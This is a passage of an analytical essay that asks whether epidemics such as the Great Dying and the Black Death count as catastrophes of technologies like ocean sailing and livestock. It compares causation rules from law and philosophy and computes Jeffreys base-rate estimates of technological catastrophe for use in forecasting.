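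Malnutrition is the clearest link. A lack of protein weakens the immune system, and a lack of vitamin A makes measles more likely to kill. Illness also raises the body's need for food while reducing appetite. Some Americans were badly nourished before Europeans arrived. Life expectancy in the cities of Mexico and Central America was 21 to 26 years, about the same as in medieval European cities. Conquest made malnutrition worse, as Spanish sheep ruined farmland in Mexico, colonists' livestock trampled crops in New England, and villages that missed a planting season because of one epidemic were hungry when the next arrived.

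European deaths under similar conditions support Jones's argument. Between 1607 and 1625, 80% of the colonists at Jamestown in Virginia died, amid hunger and disease. Measles killed over 20% of the soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War, and 40% during the siege of Paris in 1870–71. These people came from populations that had lived with measles for centuries.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

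A count in 1508 found 60,000 Indigenous people on Hispaniola. Koch and colleagues describe this as a fall of 85%, which implies a population of about 400,000 in 1492. (From las Casas's figure of 4 million, the fall would be 98.5%.) Smallpox can't have caused this fall, because the first known smallpox epidemic in the Americas came ten years after the count. Other infections may have contributed, since the first recorded outbreak on the island was in 1497, but forced labour and hunger are obvious candidates too.

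Historians can also compare neighbouring peoples who met the same diseases under different conditions. Among the Maya, the people of Lamanai lived under heavy Spanish control and died at higher rates than those of Tipu, who were more isolated. The Peruvian district of Huamanga lost only 20% of its people between 1532 and 1570, while other parts of Peru lost most of theirs. Jones reports ratios that compare each region's original population with its lowest point:

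| Region | Ratio | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Peruvian coast | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| Peruvian highlands | 3.4 to 1 | 71% |
| Mexico, worst and mildest areas | 47.8 to 1 and 6.6 to 1 | 98% and 85% |
| Nicaragua | 40 to 1 | 98% |
| Honduras | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| Chiapas, southern Mexico | 5.1 to 1 | 80% |

Jones thinks social conditions most likely explain such large differences. But in Peru and Mexico the losses varied with altitude, which affects disease directly. Malaria and intestinal parasites thrive in warm lowlands, and remote mountain villages have fewer visitors to infect them. Isolation also complicates the Maya comparison, because it protected Tipu from both the Spanish and their germs. In the table, even the less affected areas lost 70 to 85% of their people. A shared lack of earlier exposure to the diseases could explain that, but so could hunger and upheaval across the whole continent.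 Jones considers both explanations defensible.

Better evidence would come from places where the causes arrived at different times. If archaeologists could show that villages emptied before any Europeans came near, disease must have travelled ahead of them, and slavery could not have been the cause. If a village shrank only after a mission or mine opened, that would suggest that disease had not travelled ahead and that slavery could have been a cause. In the Jemez region of the American Southwest, archaeologists found that the population fell by 87% between 1541 and 1640. This confirms the scale of the loss in one area without relying on colonial population counts, but it doesn't show the cause. Skeletons can show hunger and violence, and ancient DNA can identify some infections, but smallpox and measles usually leave no mark on bone, and measles leaves no DNA.

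Neither Koch's team nor Jones gives a figure for the share of deaths due to disease alone. Koch's team treats epidemics as the main cause without dividing up the total, and Jones doubts that anyone can determine how much inherited or acquired vulnerability contributed. The share is hard to calculate partly because each cause made the others deadlier. Suppose an infection kills 30 of every 100 well-fed people and 60 of every 100 starving people, while hunger without the infection kills 5. In a starving town of 100 people with the infection, 60 die. Of those, 55 would have lived without the infection, and 30 would have lived without the hunger. These add up to 85, more than the number who died, so no single percentage describes the effect of disease alone.

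In the central case, the loss exceeds 10% of 500 million people by only 4.5 million, so even a modest correction can bring it below the 10% threshold. If war, slavery and famine caused a tenth of the loss independently of disease, the epidemics killed 49 million people, or 9.8%. If cocoliztli was a native virus and killed 9 million in 1545–1548, infections from overseas can account for at most 45.5 million, or 9.1%. The total stays above 10% after both subtractions only in the high case.

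## When an epidemic counts as a technology's catastrophe

Even a death toll well above 10% leaves the number of technological catastrophes at zero unless someone charges the deaths to a technology. Forecasters rarely explain how they decide this. They could follow any of three rules:

- Narrow rule: a technology counts if it kills people directly, as a bomb or an exploding boiler does.
- Middle rule: a technology counts if its ordinary use carried the cause of death to the victims.
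- Broad rule: a technology counts if it was any necessary condition of the deaths.

Suppose a railway reaches a town. A boiler explodes at the station and kills 10 people. A passenger arrives with cholera, and 50 people die of it. The railway also brings so much trade that the town doubles in size, and a fire in the crowded new districts kills 200. The railway is responsible for 10 deaths under the narrow rule, 60 under the middle rule and 260 under the broad rule.

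In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt sorts events by their immediate cause, so in effect he follows the narrow rule. The only event he mentions that technology could directly cause is a large nuclear war. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) avoids the problem by using a much higher threshold, human extinction. He counts past inventions that once looked threatening and asks how likely such an invention is to cause extinction. No invention has done so under any of the rules, but the choice of rule does matter at a threshold of 10%.

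### Necessary conditions and causes

The broad rule resembles the test that British and American courts most often use to decide whether someone caused harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls it the "but-for" test: would the harm have happened but for the defendant's action? This test counts too many things as causes, because almost any event has a huge number of necessary conditions. England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on timber in Scotland, oxygen in the air and Henry VIII's obesity, yet nobody would list all of these as its causes. Coincidences also pass the test. If a railway company delays a train and a flood damages it much later and further down the line, the damage would not have happened without the delay.

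Courts therefore add a second requirement, proximate cause, to pick out the causes that matter for responsibility. They have no single definition of it. Some judges ask whether the harm was foreseeable, others whether the connection was direct, and others whether something unusual happened between the act and the harm.

Philosophers disagree about whether such distinctions describe the world or only people's interests. Bebb and Beebee write in *Causal selection and egalitarianism* that many theories of causation treat all necessary conditions alike. On that view, the causes of an email being sent include the click on "send", the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. David Lewis, who developed one of the best-known theories of this kind, called the habit of singling out a few causes "invidious discrimination".

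Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, argues that the habit of singling out one cause is more systematic than Lewis thought. When lightning strikes dry leaves and starts a fire, people tend to name the lightning as the cause, because dry leaves are common and lightning is rare. Woodward thinks such choices often serve a purpose. People may want to identify the factor they could best change to prevent the outcome, or the one that comes closest to being necessary and sufficient for it.

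A forecaster's purpose is to estimate how much a technology raises the chance of a catastrophe:

increase in risk = chance of catastrophe with the technology − chance without it

Economists who study law often define causation in a similar way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they say an activity caused a harm if it made the harm more probable, because they want legal rules to give people good incentives. Forecasters also have a practical aim, which gives them a reason to prefer the middle rule.

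The narrow rule leaves out deaths that a technology made much more likely, while the broad rule includes technologies that hardly raised the risk. Writing may have been necessary for the Spanish conquest of Mexico, but most societies that learned to write never conquered another continent. The middle rule is a workable compromise because historians can often find out what carried an infection to a place, but they can't rerun history without the technology to see what would have changed. However, the middle rule misses how farming raised the risk of epidemics by creating crowds, without having to carry an infection anywhere.

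### The three-masted ship

The three-masted ship doesn't count under the narrow rule. Shipwrecks drowned many people, but nowhere near 10% of humanity.

Ocean sailing counts under the middle rule if the Great Dying reached 10%. Smallpox and measles came with sailors, colonists and enslaved Africans, and carrying people was an ordinary use of ships. The effect also followed quickly, as the first known smallpox epidemic in the Americas began in 1518, 26 years after Columbus's first voyage and about a century after shipwrights developed the three-masted design.

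The ship might not count under a strict reading of the broad rule, because Norse sailors had reached America in simpler ships, and a vessel with fewer masts might have brought smallpox eventually. Courts face the same problem when one fire burns down a house shortly before a second fire would have done so. Neither fire passes the but-for test, because the house would have burned down anyway, but courts still hold that the first fire caused the loss. Some legal theorists instead ask whether an event was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The first fire passes this test, and so does the ship, which was a necessary part of a set that included an infected passenger and a population that had never been exposed to the disease.

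An epidemic carried by ship still counts as a catastrophe of ocean sailing even if the victims were vulnerable because they had no earlier exposure to the disease. Courts reason the same way under the maxim that you take your victim as you find him. Someone who hits a person with an unusually thin skull is liable for the death even if most people would have survived the blow.

A drought that comes later is different, because courts usually excuse a defendant when an extraordinary natural event intervenes between the act and the harm. That excuse might apply to cocoliztli, which broke out during a severe drought. If a native rodent virus caused it, the ships did not carry the disease, and the middle rule excludes those deaths even without the excuse.

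### Domesticated animals

Domesticated animals don't count under the middle rule. Cattle probably carried the ancestor of the measles virus to farmers in the Old World, but the victims in the Americas caught measles from other people. Measles also killed people in Europe, Asia and Africa, but no known measles epidemic there killed 10% of humanity.

The argument for livestock is stronger under the broad rule but still uncertain. It is reasonably good for measles and doubtful for smallpox, whose ancestor may have lived in a rodent. Whether livestock were necessary for the catastrophe also depends on how many people their infections killed. In the central case, the loss was 4.5 million more than 10% of a world population of 500 million. If measles and other livestock infections accounted for more than that 4.5 million, the loss would have stayed below 10% without them. In the high case, they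 would have had to account for more than 22 million. Nobody has reliable death tolls by disease, so we don't know whether livestock were necessary in either case.

The broad rule applies to crop farming at least as well as it does to livestock. Measles needed cities as well as cattle, and crops fed those cities, so a forecaster who includes livestock because of measles should also include crops.

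Woodward's two purposes both favour attributing the epidemics to ships rather than cattle. Keeping sick people off ships would have delayed smallpox, measles and influenza, while a world without cattle might still have had smallpox. Cattle were also far from sufficient to produce measles, since people kept them for about 7,000 years before the disease appeared. Ships came much closer to being sufficient, because regular traffic from infected ports would probably have carried smallpox across the Atlantic eventually.

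### The colonisers' choices

One objection is that the conquest of the Americas resulted from human choices rather than from ships. Spanish officials and colonists chose to take land and force people to work, and slave traders chose to pack hundreds of captives below deck.

Legal theory partly supports this objection. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free and informed human action can break the causal chain between an earlier event and a harm. Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* explains that they based this on the ordinary distinction between causes and "mere conditions". Suppose someone plants a bomb but the fuse goes out, and a stranger relights it for fun. Courts would hold the stranger responsible for the resulting death. A later choice breaks the chain only if the person acts voluntarily and independently, and usually only if they intend the harm or recklessly ignore it.

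These conditions divide the Great Dying into two parts. A sailor who boarded with smallpox did not mean to start an epidemic, so his decision to sail doesn't break the causal chain. A mine owner who worked people to death knew what he was doing, so on Hart and Honoré's view he caused those deaths and the ship was only a background condition. Excluding the deaths caused by such deliberate acts could bring the central case below 10%.

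A forecaster doesn't have to make that subtraction, though. If a person's free choice always stopped a technology from counting as a cause, nuclear weapons could not count as a cause of deaths in a nuclear war, because somebody has to order the launch. A technology's risk includes what people are likely to do with it. Under the middle rule as stated, soldiers and slave raiders count too, because they also came by ship.

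People's intuitions about this are probably not a good guide, because moral judgement affects them. Bebb and Beebee describe an experiment in which 18 students read about a receptionist who runs out of pens and can't write down an important message. An administrative assistant and a professor had each taken a pen, but only assistants were allowed to. The students tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did, although the shortage depended equally on both. Many later experiments have found the same pattern. This tendency would lead people to blame the conquerors, who did something terrible, and overlook the ships, which were used in the normal way. People can be right about who deserves the blame even though the deaths depended on both the conquerors and the ships.

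The objection does show that a technology's record partly reflects the people who used it. If officials in San Francisco had not isolated the smallpox patient on the *Gold Hunter*, the ship could have caused an epidemic. A forecaster who attributes epidemic deaths to ships is estimating how dangerous ships were as Europeans used them after 1492, with the institutions they had then.

### What people could foresee

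A forecaster can count the epidemics as a catastrophe of ocean sailing even though nobody in 1492 knew about viruses or immunity. Some courts and legal theorists treat a harm as legally caused only if the defendant could have foreseen it. The usual reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are that punishing people for unforeseeable harms is unfair and doesn't deter anyone. Neither reason applies to forecasting, because a forecaster isn't trying to punish the people who built the ships.

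The objection confuses causing harm with being responsible for it. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility, which applies only to people and institutions such as states and companies. A forecaster can therefore count deaths as caused by a technology without holding anyone responsible for them.

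A base rate is useful partly because it includes harms that people failed to foresee. Engineers would learn little from the record of bridge collapses if they could already predict every way that bridges fail. Leaving unforeseen disasters out of the count would make the base rate too low.

The danger was partly foreseeable. In 1377 the Adriatic port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began making travellers from plague areas wait a month before entering the city. By Columbus's time, European officials knew that ships could bring epidemics. They could not have known that the people of a whole continent had never been exposed to smallpox, but after 1520 the colonists had seen what the disease did there, and European ships continued to arrive.

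### Remote causes

When people call an epidemic a technology's catastrophe, they mean more than that the technology was necessary for it. If being necessary were enough, nearly every disaster since the Stone Age would be technological, because crop farming fed most of the victims. Without maize and potatoes, the Americas could not have had 60 million people in 1492, and so could not have lost 54 million. By that reasoning, the farmers who domesticated maize would have contributed to the Great Dying by making the population larger.

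Many judges have felt that a cause weakens with distance in space or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Caesar crossing the Rubicon, which may have been necessary for someone to be reading its article today but isn't responsible for it in any useful sense. Critics reply that distance itself can't matter, since someone who posts poisoned sweets across a continent has still killed the person who eats them, and a bomb buried for years still causes injuries when it explodes. The number of events in between may matter more than miles or years.

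For a forecaster, long chains matter because each step might have gone differently. Measles in the Americas required at least six steps after people began to keep cattle:

1. A cattle virus infected people.
2. It adapted to spread between them.
3. Cities grew large enough to keep it going.
4. Shipwrights built vessels that could cross the Atlantic routinely.
5. An infected person boarded one, and the infection survived the voyage.
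6. It reached people ashore who could catch it.

In an invented example where each of the six steps has an 80% chance of following the previous one, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A technology that needs only the last two steps has a 0.8², or 64%, chance of leading to an epidemic. This is why a technology many steps removed from an epidemic usually gives a forecaster less reason to expect one. Domesticated animals entered this sequence at the start, and the three-masted ship entered it at the fourth step.

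The middle rule excludes most remote causes by requiring that the technology carried the cause of death to the victims. But it sets no time limit, so if a ship had brought smallpox to an isolated island a thousand years after ships were invented, the deaths would still count.

### Food, medicine and other benefits

Ships and livestock also kept many people alive. Animals provided food, clothing, transport and power for ploughs, and ships took American crops such as potatoes and maize to the Old World, where they fed growing populations.

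Cattle even helped defeat smallpox. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease that milkmaids caught from cows, and found that it protected him from smallpox. Ships then helped spread the vaccine. A Spanish expedition set out for the Americas in 1803 with 22 orphan boys. The doctors infected a few of them at a time with cowpox, using material from each group to infect the next, so that the virus would not run out of hosts before the ship landed, as smallpox often had at sea.

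The base-rate argument concerns the chance of a catastrophe, and later benefits don't change whether one happened. This holds even if these technologies saved more people than they killed, as they may well have. If benefits cancelled deaths, a technology that killed a tenth of humanity and later saved a fifth would count as harmless. The people who benefited were also mostly not the people who died. Jenner's discovery came nearly 280 years after smallpox reached the Americas.

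*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that many transformative changes do harm before they do good. Technologies that change production or help groups coordinate tend to favour those who are already powerful, often at other people's expense. The three-masted ship, for example, enriched European states long before the peoples of the Americas gained anything comparable.

Benefits matter in deciding whether to develop or use a technology. A forecaster estimating whether technology makes catastrophes more or less common overall should also count the disasters it prevented, such as famines that ships relieved by bringing grain.

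### The Black Death and the grain ships

A shipment of grain can relieve a famine and start an epidemic at the same time. This may have happened in 1347, according to a study that Martin Bauch and Ulf Büntgen published in December 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events* describes how they think the Black Death reached Europe:

1. One or more volcanoes erupted around 1345, and haze from the ash and gases cooled southern Europe. Tree rings from the Spanish Pyrenees indicate unusually cold, wet summers in 1345, 1346 and 1347.
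2. Crops failed around the Mediterranean.
3. Venice, Genoa and Pisa bought grain from the Golden Horde, a Mongol state that controlled the land around the Sea of Azov.
4. The ships probably carried fleas infected with plague as well as grain.
5. The fleas helped the bacterium pass from rodents to people in the ports, and it spread across Europe.

Bauch says that many Italian cities, including Milan and Rome, probably escaped the Black Death because they didn't need to import grain after 1345. The timing also fits a spread by sea. *Past pandemics and climate variability across the Mediterranean* reports that the plague reached Byzantine lands in August or September 1347, Sicily in October, and Egypt and southern France in November. Still, Scientific American describes the researchers' account as a hypothesis, and it is hard to be sure why any one city escaped. The volcanic part of the account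 is the newest and matters least for the count, since earlier researchers had already linked the plague to ships from the Black Sea.

The plague also travelled by land. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* places what may be its earliest known outbreak near Lake Issyk-Kul in Kyrgyzstan in 1338–1339, where herders kept horses, camels and other livestock. According to *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes*, the plague had struck the Golden Horde's capital by late 1346 and reached the borders of Mesopotamia and Persia in 1347. Trade with the Golden Horde probably took it to Alexandria, and merchants, refugees and pilgrims then spread it through Egypt and North Africa.

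Steinhardt's estimate of 122 million deaths, or 27.2% of the world's people, is very uncertain. It equals the geometric mean of 75 million and 200 million, a range that popular accounts often give, so it may be only a midpoint between two guesses. *The Natural and Clinical History of Plague* cites much lower estimates for Europe alone, one of 25 million and another of more than 50 million. With a world population of about 450 million, these are 5.6% and more than 11.1% of the total.

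The higher European figure may be an overestimate. It is based on the assumption that about half the population died everywhere, but Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, found large differences between regions. They examined pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 countries. When many farmers die, fields go out of use, so cereal pollen falls and pollen from shrubs and trees may rise. They found these signs of abandonment in central Italy, for example, but farming expanded in Poland. Many of the detailed death records come from towns, although at least three-quarters of the people in every region lived in the countryside.

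If ships brought the plague to Europe, they count under the middle rule, as they do for smallpox. But the Black Death doesn't add to the total, because Italian merchants in 1347 sailed galleys and cogs, and the only ship on the list is the three-masted ship, which appeared in the following century.

That looks like an accident of how Lipsey and his co-authors drew up their list. A forecaster could reasonably replace the entry with "sailing ships" in general. The count would still go up by at most one, because it is the number of technologies that have caused at least one catastrophe. But the wider entry would no longer depend only on the disputed death toll in the Americas, because ships may also have spread the Plague of Justinian, which killed 14.9% of humanity by Steinhardt's figures. The historian Procopius, who lived through the plague, wrote that it first appeared at the Egyptian port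 of Pelusium and always moved inland from the coast.

Plant domestication is harder to exclude. The ships sailed because Italians needed grain, and the fleas probably travelled in it, so the grain arguably carried the plague as much as the ships did. The middle rule more naturally counts the ships rather than the grain, since they carried both the grain and the fleas, but the case is close. Plant domestication clearly counts under the broad rule.

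### Cholera, influenza and COVID-19

Later epidemics spread with the help of technologies that are certainly on the list. None of these epidemics killed close to 10% of the world's people, but a consistent forecaster has to check them the same way.

| Epidemic | Deaths | Share of world population | Technology under the middle rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera in India, 1817–1917 | About 38 million | About 3.8%, over a century | Railway and iron steamship, for some of the deaths |
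| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 0.9–5.4% | Iron steamship and railway |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | About 15 million | 0.2% | Airplane |

The cholera toll is a rough total of commonly quoted estimates for India, which probably had more deaths than any other country. The percentage uses a world population of about 1 billion in 1817. Because the Great Dying lasted about a century, cholera deaths should also be counted over a century. Even then, the toll falls well short of 10%, and most of the deaths can't be attributed to ships. The disease was already present in Bengal, and pilgrims, soldiers and traders had long carried it around India. It entered Europe mainly overland, through Russia and Poland, between 1829 and 1831. Ships then took it to Britain in 1831 and to North America in 1832. Railways and iron steamships spread it faster once they became common later.

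The case for blaming transport technology is stronger for the 1918 influenza, because the disease was unlikely to survive a slow crossing with few people on board. It reached Bombay by sea and spread inland along the railways. Steinhardt's estimate of 41 million deaths is 2.2% of humanity, so under the middle rule the iron steamship and the railway would both count at a threshold of 1%. Neither would count at 10%, even if 100 million people died.

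Air travel spread COVID-19 to most of the world within a few months. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Higher estimates that include later years would at most double the percentage in the table. Steinhardt's count of catastrophes since 1950 mentions COVID-19, but an event needs to kill only 0.1% of humanity to qualify.

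These three cases count as catastrophes of transport technologies for the same reason the Great Dying does. They are too small to meet the 10% threshold, so a forecaster who uses that threshold can leave them out without treating the three-masted ship differently.

### The count under each rule

Under the broad rule, the count depends heavily on which technologies a forecaster includes. If only technologies that helped to produce or spread the infection qualify, the Great Dying adds two or three: the ship, domesticated animals and perhaps domesticated plants. Including plants is more consistent, because grain also helped to spread the Black Death.

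Taken literally, the broad rule gives a larger number. Shipwrights needed iron for nails, anchors and tools, and making iron required smelting. With plants, animals and the ship, that makes at least five technologies. Writing, the wheel, bronze and the water wheel might also count, which would include all nine technologies listed before printing. For the Black Death, the same reasoning gives at least four: plants, iron, smelting and the animals on which the Golden Horde's herders and horsemen depended.

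The table shows how many of the 24 listed technologies have caused a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity. The last column assumes that the Black Death killed at least 10% and the Great Dying killed less.

| Rule | If the Great Dying reached 10% | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1: three-masted ship | 0 |
| Middle, with the entry widened to all sailing ships | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on how many plague deaths came from infections that arrived by sea |
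| Middle, if grain also counts as a carrier of plague | 2: ship and plants | 1: plants |
| Broad, limited to the origin and spread of infection | 2 or 3: ship, animals and perhaps plants | 0 or 1: perhaps plants |
| Broad, taken literally | 5 to 9 | 4 to 8 |

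## How the count changes the base rate

Forecasters can't get a sensible probability by dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of technologies. If none of 24 technologies had caused a catastrophe, the division would give 0 ÷ 24 = 0%, which would mean that no technology could ever cause one. Twenty-four cases are far too few to establish that, just as four rolls of a die without a six don't show that the die has no six.

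Statisticians avoid this problem by starting from a prior and updating it with the record. One standard prior gives a base rate of 2% if none of the 24 technologies caused a catastrophe and 6% if one did. How much that difference matters depends on how sure the forecaster is of the count and on the kind of catastrophe in question.

### The Jeffreys estimate

Let p be the chance that a general-purpose technology causes a catastrophe at some point. The forecaster doesn't know p and estimates it in four steps:

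1. Before looking at the record, the forecaster gives every possible value of p a weight. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed weights proportional to 1 ÷ √(p × (1 − p)), a curve that statisticians call the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. It is highest near 0 and 1, with about 20% of the weight on values of p below 10% and another 20% on values above 90%.
2. For each value of p, the forecaster works out how likely the actual record would be. If the technologies are independent, the probability of k catastrophes among n technologies is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).
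3. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities gives new weights, proportional to p^(k − 0.5) × (1 − p)^(n − k − 0.5). This is another Beta distribution, with the numbers k + 0.5 and n − k + 0.5.
4. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, and here the sum is n + 1.

The result is:

Jeffreys estimate = (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

The prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary technology to the list and counting it as half a catastrophe. An older rule, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts by giving every value of p the same weight. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary technologies, one of which caused a catastrophe, so the estimate becomes (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

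For 24 technologies the figures are as follows.

| Technologies that caused a catastrophe | Jeffreys estimate | 95% interval | Width in percentage points | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0–9.8% | 9.8 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.4–17.9% | 17.5 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8–24.1% | 22.3 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 3.6–29.7% | 26.1 | 15.4% |

One catastrophe triples the Jeffreys estimate, two multiply it by five, and three multiply it by seven. These multiples depend heavily on the prior. With Laplace's rule, one catastrophe only doubles the estimate. A forecaster who thought catastrophes unlikely from the start might use a Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior, which has a mean of 10%. One catastrophe would then multiply the estimate by 11, from 0.4% to 4.4%. The increase in percentage points is a more reliable guide than the multiple, because the first catastrophe adds about four points with all three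 priors.

A longer list of technologies lowers the estimate. With 30 technologies instead of 24, the Jeffreys estimate is 1.6% for no catastrophes and 4.8% for one, so one catastrophe still triples it. The narrower definition that excludes the ship leaves at most 19 technologies. With no catastrophes among 19, the estimate is 2.5%, which is higher than the original 2%.

A few percentage points matter because the estimate is only a starting point. Freitas-Groff favours multiplying the odds by a factor that reflects the strength of each further argument. If evidence about AI itself multiplied the odds by five, a prior of 2% would rise to 9%, one of 6% to 24%, and one of 10% to 36%.

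### How much 24 cases can show

The intervals in the table come from *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), a comparison of methods for estimating a proportion from a sample. Given the prior and the count, p has a 95% chance of lying inside the interval. (For a count of zero the chance is 97.5%, because the interval extends all the way down to 0.)

Every interval is wide compared with its estimate. If one technology in 24 caused a catastrophe, the true rate could be below 1% or above 15%. The intervals also overlap so much that a record of one catastrophe rather than none is weak evidence of a higher rate. If the true rate is 4%, there is a 37.5% chance of seeing no catastrophes among 24 technologies and the same chance of seeing exactly one. Equally dangerous technologies could therefore easily have produced a record with or without the Great Dying.

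Brown and colleagues tested how often different intervals contain the true value. The formula in most textbooks, which adds and subtracts a margin around k ÷ n, did badly. For zero catastrophes in 24 it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, and for one it runs from −4% to 12%. The Jeffreys interval did much better, and on average it contained the true value about as often as it should, even in small samples. It was less reliable where the true value was very close to 0, which is where the rate of technological catastrophes may well lie. Their correction raises the upper limit for a count of zero to:

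1 − 0.025^(1/24) ≈ 14.2%

If the true rate were 14.2%, the chance of seeing no catastrophes among 24 technologies would still be 2.5%. The notes at the end of Steinhardt's draft mention a rougher shortcut, the rule of three. After n cases without an event, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, which is 12.5% here. So even if forecasters accept a count of zero, it doesn't rule out a one in ten risk.

These intervals show only how far the count could differ from the true rate by chance. They do not allow for mistakes in the list, the death tolls or the attribution.

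### When the attribution is uncertain

A forecaster who isn't sure whether a technology counts doesn't have to choose between yes and no. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the ship counts and a 50% chance that domesticated animals do. The expected count is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and the estimate is:

(1.4 + 0.5) ÷ 25 = 7.6%

The same answer comes from averaging over the possible counts. If the two attributions are independent, there is a 5% chance that neither technology counts, a 50% chance that exactly one does, and a 45% chance that both do:

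0.05 × 2% + 0.50 × 6% + 0.45 × 10% = 7.6%

The attributions probably aren't independent, since someone who counts livestock diseases will almost certainly count ocean sailing too. This changes the chances that the count is zero, one or two, but not the expected count, so the estimate is still 7.6%. The interval does change with the uncertainty in the count, and runs from under 1% to about 22% if the attributions are independent.

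However, the 7.6% figure is based on the assumption that the Great Dying killed at least 10% of humanity, which is uncertain. The 50% chance for animals also looks high, since animals don't count under the middle rule. The table shows how the base rate changes when a forecaster includes these doubts. Its percentages for the ship and animals apply only if the death toll reached 10%.

| Chance that the toll reached 10% | Ship counts | Animals count | Expected count | Jeffreys estimate |
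|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% | 1.4 | 7.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.7 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 4.0% |
| 25% | 90% | 10% | 0.25 | 3.0% |

The lower rows fit the historical evidence better, and they give an estimate of 3 to 5% instead of 2%. The probabilities are illustrative, but an estimate far above 5% would require confidence about both the death toll and the livestock origin of the diseases. A forecaster who broadens the ship entry to include all sailing ships should use a somewhat higher figure, because the Black Death could then count too.

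### One event and two technologies

If ships and livestock both count, two of the 24 technologies have caused a catastrophe, but it was the same catastrophe. A forecaster therefore has to choose between counting technologies, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 10%, and counting catastrophes, which gives 6%.

Car crashes raise the same problem. If two of a town's 24 cars collide with each other, 2 in 24 cars have had a crash, but the town has had one crash. Someone buying a 25th car should count cars to estimate how likely it is to be in a crash, while the ambulance service should count crashes to estimate how many to expect. In the same way, a forecaster should count technologies to estimate how likely AI is to play some part in a catastrophe, and count events to estimate how many catastrophes each new technology adds.

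Even when technologies are the right thing to count, the 10% estimate rests on weaker evidence than a count of two suggests. The Jeffreys formula treats each technology as an independent test, but ships and animals were not independent. If smallpox and measles had killed far fewer people in the Americas, both technologies would have dropped out of the count. The interval of 1.8 to 24.1% is therefore too narrow.

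The problem is worse if the broad rule is taken literally, because the Great Dying then counts as a catastrophe of between five and nine technologies. That single event would raise the Jeffreys estimate from 2% to between 22 and 38%.

One solution is to divide each event among the technologies responsible for it. If ships and livestock each count for half of the Great Dying, the total count is one and the estimate is 6%. The exact shares don't matter, because they always add up to the number of events. This makes 6% easier to defend than 10%, even for a forecaster who is certain that livestock contributed.

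A technology can also cause more than one disaster. A count of technologies includes it only once, so a technology that caused ten disasters counts the same as a technology that caused one.

### The choice of outcome

The Great Dying affects only some forecasts, depending on how many people must die, and how quickly, for an event to count. The table applies the middle rule and keeps the original list of 24.

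| Outcome | Epidemics that qualify | Technologies that count | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | None | None | 2% |
| 10% of humanity dead over a century | The Great Dying, if it killed enough people | None, or the three-masted ship | 2% or 6% |
| 10% of humanity dead within a decade | None that listed technologies carried | None | 2% |
| 1% of humanity dead within a decade | Smallpox in Mexico, 1519–1520; influenza, 1918–1920; perhaps cocoliztli, 1545–1548 | Three-masted ship, iron steamship, railway | 14% |

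The formula gives 2% for extinction and 2% for the loss of 10% of humanity within a decade, because the count is zero and the prior is the same. These estimates can't both be right. Extinction within a decade would also kill at least 10% of humanity, and many disasters could kill a tenth of humanity without killing everyone, so extinction must be less likely. A forecaster should start from a much lower prior for extinction.

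Counting the Great Dying can make a large difference to the estimate for a loss of 10% over a century, raising it from 2% to 6% under the middle rule. Under the broad rule, adding animals raises it to 10% and adding plants as well raises it to 14%, though this involves double counting. The list is also a little too long for this outcome, because the computer, lean production, the Internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology are all less than a century old and have not had a full century to cause such a loss. Without them, the class has 19 members, and the estimate is 2.5% with no catastrophes and 7.5% with one.

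The Great Dying as a whole does not count if the deaths must occur within a decade. In the central case, 10.9% of the world's people died over 108 years, or about 1% a decade. The deaths came in bursts, but even the worst Mexican epidemic in Steinhardt's table killed only 1.7% of humanity. In his notes, Steinhardt spreads his own lower toll for the colonisation of the Americas over two centuries and gets 0.1% for a five-year period. The Black Death meets the time limit, so it could count if the forecaster widened the entry for the ship or treated grain as a carrier of plague.

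Whether a time limit makes sense depends on why the deaths took so long. A comment in the same notes, about wars that lasted for generations, suggests that such events would happen faster today. For the Great Dying, this is a reason to ignore the limit. Smallpox took decades to reach the Americas, while COVID-19 spread around the world in months. But people today can develop vaccines and close borders, so a faster epidemic wouldn't necessarily kill as large a share of the population.

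At a threshold of 1% within a decade, the evidence contradicts the claim in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* that no technology has caused a catastrophe, unless a forecaster uses the narrow rule. The smallpox epidemic in Mexico qualifies only if Mexico had a large population, but the 1918 influenza qualifies either way. Even without the Mexican epidemic, the iron steamship and the railway would count because of the influenza, and the estimate would be 10%. Cocoliztli adds no technology if smallpox already puts the ship on the list. The two world wars might add others, because trains and trucks carried soldiers to the front and aircraft carried bombs.

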